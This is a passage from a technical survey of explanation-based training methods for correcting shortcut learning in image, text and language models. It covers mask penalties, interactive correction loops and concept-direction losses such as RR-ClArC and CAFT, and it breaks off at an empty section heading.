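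Even if human masks cause a gain in accuracy, better explanations may not be the reason. On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues tested each of their four terms separately. Alignment raised out-of-distribution accuracy the most, to 41.6%, followed by sufficiency (40.9%), invariance (38.9%) and uncertainty (38.3%). Acting directly on explanations therefore helped here. Alignment also raised the average rank correlation between the model's explanations and the human scores from 0.29 to 0.37. Using all four terms gave the highest accuracy but lowered this correlation to 0.23, below that of the uncorrected model, so a general increase in plausibility cannot explain the gain.

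### When agreement predicts a correct answer

Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility matters only when an explanation is faithful. When they compared whole models, average plausibility correlated weakly with accuracy (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). They then examined 4 million individual predictions from their CLEVR-XAI models.

For each prediction, they measured how far the model's confidence fell when only the boxes with the highest attributions remained, and how far it fell when those boxes were removed. An explanation is more faithful if the first drop is small and the second is large. They took both measurements with the top 10%, 25% and 50% of boxes and averaged the results.

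They sorted the predictions into three groups by faithfulness and, within each group, fitted a curve relating plausibility to the probability of a correct answer. In the most faithful group, this probability rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness. This makes sense, because whether a person agrees with an unfaithful explanation reveals little about the evidence the model used.

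Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not be causal. An image with one large, obvious object could produce both a correct answer and a plausible explanation. The most faithful group also probably contains more confident predictions, because removing boxes can't lower a prediction's probability by more than its starting value. A prediction made with a probability of 0.3, for example, can't drop by 0.8. Showing that plausible, faithful explanations cause correct answers would require changing the explanations independently of the question's difficulty.

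Ying and colleagues also checked whether measures of correct reasoning predict how well a model will handle unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data. The three measures were accuracy with only the important boxes, stability when unimportant boxes were added, and confidence when only unimportant boxes remained. They fitted statistical models to 90 trained networks at a time and tested the predictions on 10 others. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding the three measures lowered the correlation to 0.852, and the best single measure reached only 0.333 on its own. They still consider the measures desirable goals, but do not recommend them for predicting generalisation.

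The out-of-distribution tests may be part of the problem. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined several such tests, including versions of GQA and VQA-HAT built with the VisFIS procedure. They classified each answer by whether it was correct and whether it relied on the objects relevant to the question. On their GQA test, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but two-thirds of those correct answers did not rely properly on the relevant objects. If a model can pass a test without reasoning correctly, a measure of correct reasoning is unlikely to predict its accuracy on that test well.

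Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that is harder to pass this way. The models receive a description of each object instead of its pixels. The test keeps each question but changes the description of the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changes too. UpDn scored only 16.3% on this test. When Reich and Schultz retrained it with more accurate descriptions of the relevant objects, its score rose to 64.4%. Its accuracy on the original questions rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%, which barely reflected the large improvement in its use of the image.

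### Chest X-rays

Medical images give clearer examples of accuracy and plausibility changing separately. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. In the training data, 90% of the images with pneumonia came from one view, and in the test data the relationship was reversed. The masks were boxes that radiology experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

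One of their methods, ActDiff, compares the network's activations for an image with those for a copy whose pixels outside the box have been shuffled:

L_task + λ · ‖h(x) − h(x_masked)‖

Here h is the vector of activations just before the network's output. ActDiff is a perturbation-based loss and uses no explainer. Viviano and colleagues compared it with two gradient-based losses, GradMask and the 2017 input-gradient penalty, and with ordinary training on the shuffled copies. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which chance is 0.5. For plausibility, they took the pixels with the largest input gradients and divided their overlap with the box by the total area that the two covered:

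| Training | AUC, view reversed | Overlap, view reversed | AUC, no link between view and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 2017 input-gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly (from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients). GradMask gave the most plausible maps, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. That is still much higher than 0.20, so the network had apparently stopped relying on the view without learning to recognise pneumonia. Someone choosing a network by its saliency maps would have picked GradMask over ActDiff.

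The type of shortcut helps explain the mismatch. The direction of an X-ray affects the whole image, including the area inside the box, so no mask can separate it from the disease. Viviano and colleagues also point out that a convolutional network can learn a pattern from inside the box and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere, which would produce attribution outside the box.

Viviano and colleagues made images containing one or two crosses and a shortcut with a fixed location, a small square in one of the lower corners. The square revealed the class during training and misled the network afterwards. On these images, networks with more plausible integrated-gradients maps tended to have higher AUCs. This relationship disappeared on the X-rays.

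ActDiff also hurt performance when the view had no connection with the disease. Its AUC was then 0.60, against 0.76 for the uncorrected network. In a similar experiment on enlarged hearts, with X-rays from two hospital collections and no link between collection and disease, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63. It is evidently a strong regulariser, restricting what the network can learn. A run with randomly placed boxes would show how much of its benefit depends on masking the right area.

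### Text classifiers

On text, explanation losses have improved performance mostly on unfamiliar data. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, trained the language model BigBird on short film reviews and tested it on three other collections of reviews. They combined three explainers with six formulas for comparing an attribution with the words that annotators had highlighted. One of the best combinations penalised the absolute difference between the highlights and the last layer's attention:

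| Training | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Attention loss | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |

They also trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With input × gradient as the explainer, the best explanation loss raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar collection from 46.2 to 55.3. The choice of explainer made a large difference. With UNIREX, which trains a separate component to produce attributions, models often did worse than with no explanation loss, and F1 on the same collection fell as low as 40.9.

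Joshi and colleagues tested models on contrast sets as well as other datasets. To make a contrast set, people make small edits to a text that change its meaning. The researchers counted how often a model classified both the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews, this share rose from 73.9% to 81.3% with the attention loss above. On sentence pairs, the best result for any loss was 19.3%, up from 16.8%. Contrast sets come closer to checking behaviour than accuracy on another dataset does, but they don't isolate the words that the explanation loss was meant to suppress.

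The comparison model had no explanation loss, so random highlights or general smoothing could have produced some of the gains. The results come from only three training runs per setting, and the comparison model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With 18 combinations and four unfamiliar collections, about four of the 72 comparisons would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

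Joshi and colleagues also tried replacing the highlights for each review with general lists of positive and negative words. With input × gradient, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with the highlights, so detailed annotation was unnecessary. But sentiment words still carry useful information, and randomly chosen words would better test whether the content of the annotations matters. Ferreira and colleagues later found that guiding attention can improve results on unfamiliar reviews while other explainers show almost no change, which is another reason for caution.

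### Controls that separate the causes

Researchers need to compare real masks with random ones before they credit explanations with an improvement. The random masks should match the real ones in size and shape, and researchers should tune λ separately for them. Swapping masks between images is a simple way to get random masks, but it fails when the shortcut is always in the same corner, because the swapped mask still covers it. Moving the mask within each image solves that problem.

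The study should also include a matched regulariser, such as a penalty on the whole gradient or well-tuned weight decay, to show how much improvement smoothing alone can produce. This control complements random masks, which can train a model to ignore something it needs, as they may have done with VisFIS. The regulariser should reduce the gradients by about as much as the explanation loss does, or the comparison may only show that one penalty was stronger.

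Training accuracy helps to identify a method that works by making the model forget. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that uses the right regions should improve in both training and testing. That standard is too strict when the shortcut is useful in training, because a model that stops using it can lose training accuracy. A better warning sign is that training accuracy falls by a similar amount with real and random masks. With HINT, it fell to 73.9% with real masks and 72.0% with random ones.

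None of these comparisons shows directly what the model uses, so the study also needs a behavioural test. Quintin proposes a related test of the explainer itself. The researcher masks every feature the task requires and raises the penalty until the explainer gives those features almost no importance. Accuracy should then collapse if the explainer can constrain the model. If it stays high, the model has learned to use the features in a way the explainer doesn't detect.

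Recent studies have adopted some of these controls. Dembinsky and colleagues tested the four VisFIS terms separately on images with artificial shortcuts and used a behavioural test. The sufficiency term raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, three times as much as the terms that act on attributions. On images without a shortcut, no term helped noticeably. This suggests the gains came from correcting the shortcut, although smoothing might also help most where a shortcut is strong. Combining the terms did not reliably add their benefits, contrary to the VisFIS results. Dembinsky and colleagues leave training on deliberately uninformative masks to future work.

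*From Attribution to Action* (2025) comes closer to a control with meaningless masks. It trains an image classifier's saliency maps to match masks from a second network. One comparison used each pixel's brightness as the mask instead. This did worse than the learned masks but better than training without an explanation loss. The paper presents the result as support for explanation-based training, but it could also mean that part of the benefit comes from almost any penalty on the saliency map. Brightness is not a random mask, though, since bright areas may coincide with objects.

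*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses maps to locate regions associated with a shortcut, then rescales the network's internal features there, without retraining. It also tested displaced maps, whose values had been moved far from their original positions, with mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, the real maps raised the worst-group score of the network ResNet50 from 20.8 to 74.8. Displaced maps gave an average of 21.1, so the gain depended on the correct locations. For another network, InceptionV3, the real maps raised the score from 17.2 to 38.0 and the displaced ones raised it to 27.1. Nearly half of that gain may therefore have been unrelated to location, though the results for displaced maps varied widely.

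Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, applied a similar control to a vision-language model, which gives written answers to questions about images. They recorded people's eye movements during 7,109 visual problems, had another model write a reasoning step for each place a person had looked, and fine-tuned the vision-language model on these steps. This method trains the model to imitate written reasoning instead of penalizing its attributions, but the same question arises about whether human guidance causes a gain.

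A model trained on reasoning written from real eye movements averaged 55.9% accuracy, compared with 55.8% when the eye movements were swapped between problems and 64.2% when the reasoning was written without gaze data. The real recordings did make the image locations in the model's reasoning match human gaze much better, with an alignment score of 1.04 bits per fixation against 0.01 for the swapped ones. Accuracy rose to 65.3% with a more flexible version that let the writing model choose which gaze points to use and add others. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the flexible version and the version without gaze data both reached 68.8%, although the flexible version still matched human gaze more closely.

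## What more is needed when people inspect and correct the explanations?

On Decoy-MNIST, the experimenter knows the shortcut in advance, so the explanation only has to let the penalty change the model's weights. In a hospital, often nobody knows the shortcut, so a person has to read an explanation, notice the error and mark it. The explanation must then also show accurately what the model relies on, because nobody will make a mask for a shortcut that it doesn't show. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also treats detection and mitigation as separate steps, with mitigation depending on detection.

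### The interactive loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, gave this second kind of loop its name and a method, CAIPI. It extends active learning, in which an algorithm chooses examples from a large unlabelled pool for a person to label. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks an example, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME explains the prediction.
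3. A person sees the example, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects what is wrong.
4. The algorithm adds the corrected example to the training data and refits the model.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out or the model seems good enough.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects only the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. Ordinary active learning can't handle this last case, because the label is already correct.

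### Correction by counterexamples

CAIPI turns each marked part into training data by making several copies of the example with the same label but with that part changed. The new content can be random, an alternative value, or the corresponding part of another example from the same class. Borrowing from the same class fails when the shortcut is the same throughout a class, as on Decoy-MNIST, where every training image of a 3 has a square of the same shade.

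Teso and Kersting use a linear classifier to explain why this works. Its score is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + b, and only φ₁ is relevant. A max-margin classifier requires every positive example to score at least 1, and the examples that score exactly 1 help determine the boundary. Suppose two positive counterexamples have the same φ₁, but φ₂ is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If both score exactly 1, then w₁φ₁ + b = w₁φ₁ + w₂ + b, so w₂ must be zero. If one of them scores more than 1, w₂ can be nonzero.

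This kind of correction needs the explanation only to find the error. The explanation is not part of the loss, so training can't lower the loss by changing the explanation. The explainer can be slow and doesn't have to be differentiable. It can also be somewhat noisy, as long as the person can still see the problem. LIME sometimes gave different explanations of the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it identified most often.

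On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, one counterexample per training image raised test accuracy from 48.2% to 82.1%, and five raised it to 85.8%. The input-gradient penalty reached 85.3%. The experimenters already knew where the decoys were, so these figures measure only the correction step. When Teso and Kersting ran the whole loop of inspecting and correcting explanations, they used a simulated annotator that marked every wrong part and made no mistakes.

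Even perfect feedback did not always help. On the 5-by-5-pixel images from the 2017 study, the corrections steered one linear classifier towards the intended rule but had little effect on another, whose regularisation was less suited to rules that use only a few features.

### The plant-disease study

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to a real scientific problem. They cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some inoculated with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot, and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. A hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one, imaged each disc on five consecutive days. This gave 504 images of healthy tissue and 1,906 of inoculated tissue. Only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots.

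A network trained on the full spectrum reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes), which seemed too good for such a difficult task. The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for the test images and grouped similar maps. For inoculated samples, the maps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements showed that the agar reflected light differently under healthy and inoculated leaves, so the shortcut existed in the data.

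A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason. The masks therefore covered everything except the leaf, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty on gradients at the last convolutional layer. This was a single round, and one general decision supplied the masks for every image. They had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background with a constant average value:

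| Test images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, chance is 50%, so the uncorrected network depended heavily on the background. The corrected network did much better, but it still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may have kept using the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have disrupted its predictions.

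The researchers could not reliably correct a second network, which used only red, green and blue. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable maps in every run. They point out that the corrected full-spectrum network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range. The colour network lacked that information, so it had less to use in place of the agar.

Schramowski and colleagues chose λ by looking at the Grad-CAM maps. They therefore used Grad-CAM to find the problem, shape the penalty and judge when the correction was strong enough. Only the tests with replaced backgrounds measured the network's behaviour. The researchers state that their approach assumes that both the explanations and the feedback are faithful.

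### What people conclude from a map

People seem to take explanations at face value. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three scripted learning sessions with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% believed the machine had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and 12% when they did not. In a study with 106 participants, Schramowski and colleagues found that explanations pointing to a wrong rule significantly lowered trust, while correct ones did not raise it significantly above the level without explanations.

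People react less strongly to real attributions from faulty models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault and tested 15 explainers. For one fault, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them as a shortcut. Most of the explainers gave the background substantial importance.

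In another test, 10% of the training images had swapped labels. The attribution for a mislabelled image was similar to the one from a network trained with the correct label, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99. An explanation may therefore reveal a shortcut but is unlikely to reveal a wrong label.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants rated whether they would recommend each model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model with the background shortcut received median ratings of 2 with input gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the models with other faults mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A shortcut model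 gives mostly correct predictions on familiar data, so people testing it on such data would see few wrong predictions to alert them to the fault.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The sky and bamboo backgrounds are easy to recognise as a problem. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network used this signal as a shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network a shortcut model if more than 85% of those images switched to the linked class, and a normal model if fewer than 10% did.

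The table shows SSIM scores for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Maps of an untagged image from the two models | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model did not use it. Clark and colleagues even found that networks trained without watermarks gave watermarked areas more importance than networks that had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

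False alarms probably do less harm in this loop than missed shortcuts, which go uncorrected. If a person marks a tag that the model already ignores, the penalty changes the model very little. The harm is mainly wasted effort, unless the mark also covers something useful.

Guided backpropagation marked the known tag best, although it did badly on the original randomization test. When the image had no tag, its maps from the two models looked very similar, so they would hardly have helped anyone notice the problem. The input-gradient maps differed more, but a person inspecting one model has no normal copy to compare it with, and the maps from two normal models might differ as much. None of the explainers reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

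Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Without explanations, the median rating of the shortcut model was 4 out of 5 in both groups. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3 in both groups, so the maps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. People rejected it only when they had received the warning and used a method that tests a model for concepts the user names.

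They advise using attributions to confirm a suspected shortcut. The user chooses images that contain it and computes the attribution for the class linked to that shortcut.

### Which images the person sees

An attribution can't highlight something that is not in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a classifier that recognises sheep by an added patch. On a misclassified test image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause of the error. The paper instead traces the prediction to influential training images, where the patch is visible, and computes attribution maps for those.

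Active learning can make this problem worse because it usually selects examples the model is uncertain about for people to review, while shortcuts tend to make a model confident. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on knee X-rays where hospital tags appeared mostly on healthy knees. Tags appeared in 25% of randomly chosen images, 56% of the images the network was most certain about, and only 2% of those it was least certain about.

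Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) describe a related problem, which they call narrative bias, in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*. When the machine chooses which predictions to explain, its explanations mostly leave out the errors nobody knows about, so the user can overestimate the model. They propose letting the user choose the examples, guided by a summary of the whole model.

Combining many maps can also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into segments and tabulates the average importance of each. This exposed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses an automated method to find sounds that recur in the explanations. The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned,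 described the fourth (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms.

People can't correct some shortcuts because they can't recognise them, even when a map highlights the right place. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* gives the example of networks that can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, using features that clinicians generally can't identify.

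### After the first round

Repeated rounds add a further risk. Suppose an explainer's map highlights a calibration patch, a dermatologist marks it, and training penalises that explainer's scores on the patch. If the next map no longer highlights the patch, the dermatologist can't tell from the map whether the network has stopped using the patch or training has changed only the map.

If half of all corrections work, and the map looks clean after 95% of the successful ones and 90% of the failed ones, a clean map raises the probability of success only from 50% to 51%. If the map came from an explainer not used in training, and looked clean after 95% of successes but only 30% of failures, a clean map would raise the probability to 76%.

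Friedrich and colleagues report a case like this on skin lesions. A penalty on Grad-CAM reduced the share of the masked area that Grad-CAM highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%, but LIME still highlighted 34.7% of it, down from 63.6%. Test accuracy stayed at 88.4%. LIME may be overstating the remaining reliance, but to someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps, the problem would look completely fixed, and they would have no reason to investigate.

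This can end the loop too early. Once the map looks right, the person stops marking it, so training gets no more masks for the shortcut. Counterexamples reduce this risk because they leave the map out of the loss.

### Marking wrong regions or right ones

A person can mark what the model should ignore or what it should use. Friedrich and colleagues think it is usually easier to know what the model should ignore. They also point out that rewarding a model for using the right region does not necessarily stop it from using the wrong one as well.

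Their experiments include two methods based on Grad-CAM, one that penalises wrong regions and one, HINT, that rewards right ones. On Decoy-MNIST, HINT reached 96.6% accuracy, about the same as the penalty. On the Fashion-MNIST version, the penalty raised accuracy from 58.3% to 78.6%, while HINT left it at 58.2%. The maps did not reliably reflect these results. On Decoy-MNIST, HINT raised accuracy by almost 18 points but made Grad-CAM highlight more of the decoy than before.

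*Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared marking wrong regions with marking right ones, using simulated masks on two decoy versions of Fashion-MNIST. The decoy's corner was random in one version and depended on the class in the other. Marking wrong regions gave accuracies of 85.5% and 86.2%, against 85.2% and 84.5% for marking right ones. Marking wrong regions also made the Grad-CAM maps overlap more with the clothes.

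Hagos and colleagues conclude that marking wrong regions is more valuable. But the uncorrected networks had the highest accuracies, 87.7% and 88.0%. The decoys evidently did them little harm, so the experiment can't show which kind of feedback is better at removing a harmful shortcut.

Earlier results also disagree. Chefer's team found that penalising importance in the background mattered more, while Ying's team found that rewarding agreement with human scores mattered more. The reward Ying's team used compares the whole pattern of scores, so it also discourages importance in the wrong places. Marking wrong regions is still the safer default when experts are unsure what a correct explanation looks like, as in the plant study.

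### How well people give feedback

Recent user studies suggest that people can correct obvious errors reliably. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 participants in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could control when its errors appeared.

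The corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether the errors came early or late. But every participant knew that the box belonged on the face, and they did not have to discover an unfamiliar shortcut or interpret a diffuse heatmap.

People's trust in a system is a poor measure of whether a correction worked. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when it had become more accurate. They suggest that correcting errors makes the errors more memorable. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports a similar effect in an extended experiment. It notes that the studies in which feedback increased trust used more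 subjective tasks, where people adjusted a system to their own preferences.

### Masks from vision-language models

Marking images one by one takes a lot of expert time. Koebler and colleagues instead have an expert write a short description of each class. An explainer related to SHAP finds the areas that contributed to a prediction, and an algorithm groups them into a few regions. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares each region with the description and classifies it as relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant regions become the mask for the 2017 input-gradient penalty.

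On the knee X-rays, they also tried two other models. A verdict counted as accurate if a region marked as irrelevant really contained part of a hospital tag:

| Model that judged the regions | Accurate verdicts | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Better verdicts went with larger gains, although GPT-5's results varied by about 9 points between runs. Mostly wrong verdicts still led to a 9-point gain, which suggests that some of the improvement may not depend on marking the right place.

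Eighteen people with data-science experience agreed with GPT-4o's choice of regions in 88% of cases. They found the corrected maps more sensible in 86% of cases, but this figure measures only plausibility.

The vision-language model replaces the person who reads the map, but it still depends on the map. If the explainer missed a tag on the knee images, the tag would not form its own region, and the model would have nothing to reject. The skin-lesion experiment depended less on the explainer detecting the shortcut. The description made clear what the network should use, so the model rejected every region outside the lesion, including some without a visible shortcut.

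*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a way to label image regions without relying on attribution maps. The method alters parts of an image, measures how much the answers of several vision-language models change, and labels the regions with the largest effect as evidence for the answer. These are the regions the models use, which are not always the ones they should use. If the models all share a shortcut, the method will label it as evidence, and a person still has to notice the mistake.

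## Do the requirements change for concepts inside a model and for its own words?

No mask can isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as the extra brightness of scans from one hospital's X-ray machine. But the shortcut may correspond to a direction inside the network. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, called activations, and brightening an image may shift these numbers in roughly the same way whatever the image shows. An explanation loss can then penalise the model's response to shifts in that direction.

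### Penalising a direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced such a loss, RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), in *From Hope to Safety*. It splits the network at a chosen layer. The lower part turns an image x into activations a(x), and the upper part g turns those into a class score. A vector h points from the activations of images without the shortcut towards those of images with it. The loss is

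( ∇ₐ g(a(x)) · h )²

The quantity in brackets is the slope of the score along h. The method applies the 2017 input-gradient penalty to a hidden layer, with a direction in place of a mask. People only have to label which images contain the shortcut, not where it is.

Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to the chosen one and fine-tune the rest. If those layers were also trained, the direction h might stop representing the shortcut, and training could lower the penalty by encoding the shortcut in another direction.

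They tested four shortcuts. They brightened hand X-rays from one age group, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images, and added a timestamp to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. The fourth was already in a collection of celebrity photographs, where people wearing collars seldom have blond hair. These are the accuracies of one network, VGG-16, on images that contain the shortcut:

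| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Shortcut direction added during training | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| Shortcut direction neutralised at test time | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

The input-gradient penalty did little against the brightness and hidden-message shortcuts, because the mask for each covers the whole image. RR-ClArC had the highest or joint highest accuracy on images with the shortcut in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. On images without the shortcut, VGG-16 lost at most two points of accuracy, but the other two networks sometimes lost four or five.

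Dreyer and colleagues also measured how often the slope along h was positive. After the correction, this share was usually closer to the 50% they expect from a model insensitive to h. That check uses the same direction as the loss, so the accuracies are better evidence. Delzer and Bender found some corrections, including a penalty of this kind, less consistent than training on generated counterfactuals.

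With several classes, the penalty depends on how the loss combines their scores. Let s_k be the slope of class k's score along h. Adding the scores first gives a penalty of (Σ s_k)², which is zero if the shortcut raises one score by 5 and lowers another by 5. Dreyer and colleagues multiply each score by a random sign for every image before adding them. The cross terms then cancel on average and leave Σ s_k², which is zero only if no score responds to the shortcut.

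They can also penalise a single class. This taught the network to ignore the timestamp when identifying a tench, without hurting its accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", where a timestamp resembles real evidence. But it reopens the softmax loophole, because the network could still learn to use the timestamp to favour "tench" by lowering every other score instead of raising the one for "tench".

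### A wrong or incomplete direction

Researchers often find h by training a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from those without it, then using the classifier's weights as the direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the direction that best separates two groups may not lead from one to the other.

Suppose a calibration patch raises hidden unit 1 by 1, while the image's contrast, which is unrelated to the patch, raises units 1 and 2 equally. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the contrast and detects the patch perfectly, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1), but the patch's true direction is (1, 0). If the upper part of the network computes w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2, the penalty along the classifier's direction is (w₁ − w₂)². Gradient descent on this penalty alone moves the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. The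 penalty is then zero, but the patch still has half its original effect. The network's response to contrast, which depends on w₁ + w₂, is unchanged.

As a remedy, Pahde and colleagues propose subtracting the average activations of images without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if contrast is similar in both groups. Dreyer and colleagues added shortcuts to images and measured how VGG-16's activations changed. The average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the direction found by subtraction, and below 0.6 with directions from linear classifiers. Using the better-aligned direction in RR-ClArC also gave the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut.

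Even a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to h has a component perpendicular to h that is 44% of the vector's length. At 0.6, the figure is 80%. The loss does not penalise that component, and if the shortcut predicts the training labels, using the shortcut lowers the task loss.

A direction can also capture more than the intended concept. If patches appear only on benign lesions, subtracting the average for all unpatched images gives a direction that mixes the patch with other differences between benign and malignant lesions. Penalising that direction would weaken legitimate evidence. Comparing benign images with and without patches avoids this problem, but no such comparison can separate two concepts that the network represents along the same direction. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy rises with λ up to a point and then falls, and they expect strong penalties to be harmful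 when the direction is misaligned or entangled with something useful.

Heatmaps are a poor way to check a direction. On the three datasets with added shortcuts, heatmaps for all the directions highlighted the shortcut about equally well, although the directions differed greatly in alignment.

This loss also measures the slope only at training points, so, like the input-gradient penalty, it can miss changes in the score between them. The exception is a network in which only averaging and one linear layer follow the chosen layer. The slope is then the same everywhere, so if it is zero along h, no movement along h changes the score, however large.

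### Removing a concept during training

In a language model, the unwanted concept might be a trait such as sycophancy. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, removes the concept's directions from the model's activations while it trains. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together represent the concept, the method replaces each activation vector a with

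a − VVᵀa

If the concept is the first coordinate, for example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). CAFT applies the same projection to the gradients on the backward pass, so the task loss doesn't train earlier layers to produce more of the concept.

CAFT has no explanation loss, so there is no attribution for training to manipulate. But although ablating a concept can stop the model from learning to rely on it more, it can also leave any existing reliance in place. In a linear output w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, setting a₁ to zero also makes the derivative of the task loss with respect to w₁ zero. Without weight decay, w₁ keeps its old value, which takes effect again when training ends and the projection stops. RR-ClArC, which penalises the concept instead of ablating it, would push w₁ towards zero.

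The choice of directions matters just as much here. If V omits a direction that carries the trait, the model can still learn the trait through that direction, and if V includes a direction the task needs, the model has to learn the task without it.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of CAFT in nine set-ups where the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one, the data was harmful advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the aim was a model that answered in French without becoming harmful in general. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, including the paper's own. That method temporarily attaches a component that already has the unwanted trait, which reduces the pressure on the model itself to learn it during training. The results varied widely between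 set-ups and had wide confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence against ablation.

### Training a model to name the important word

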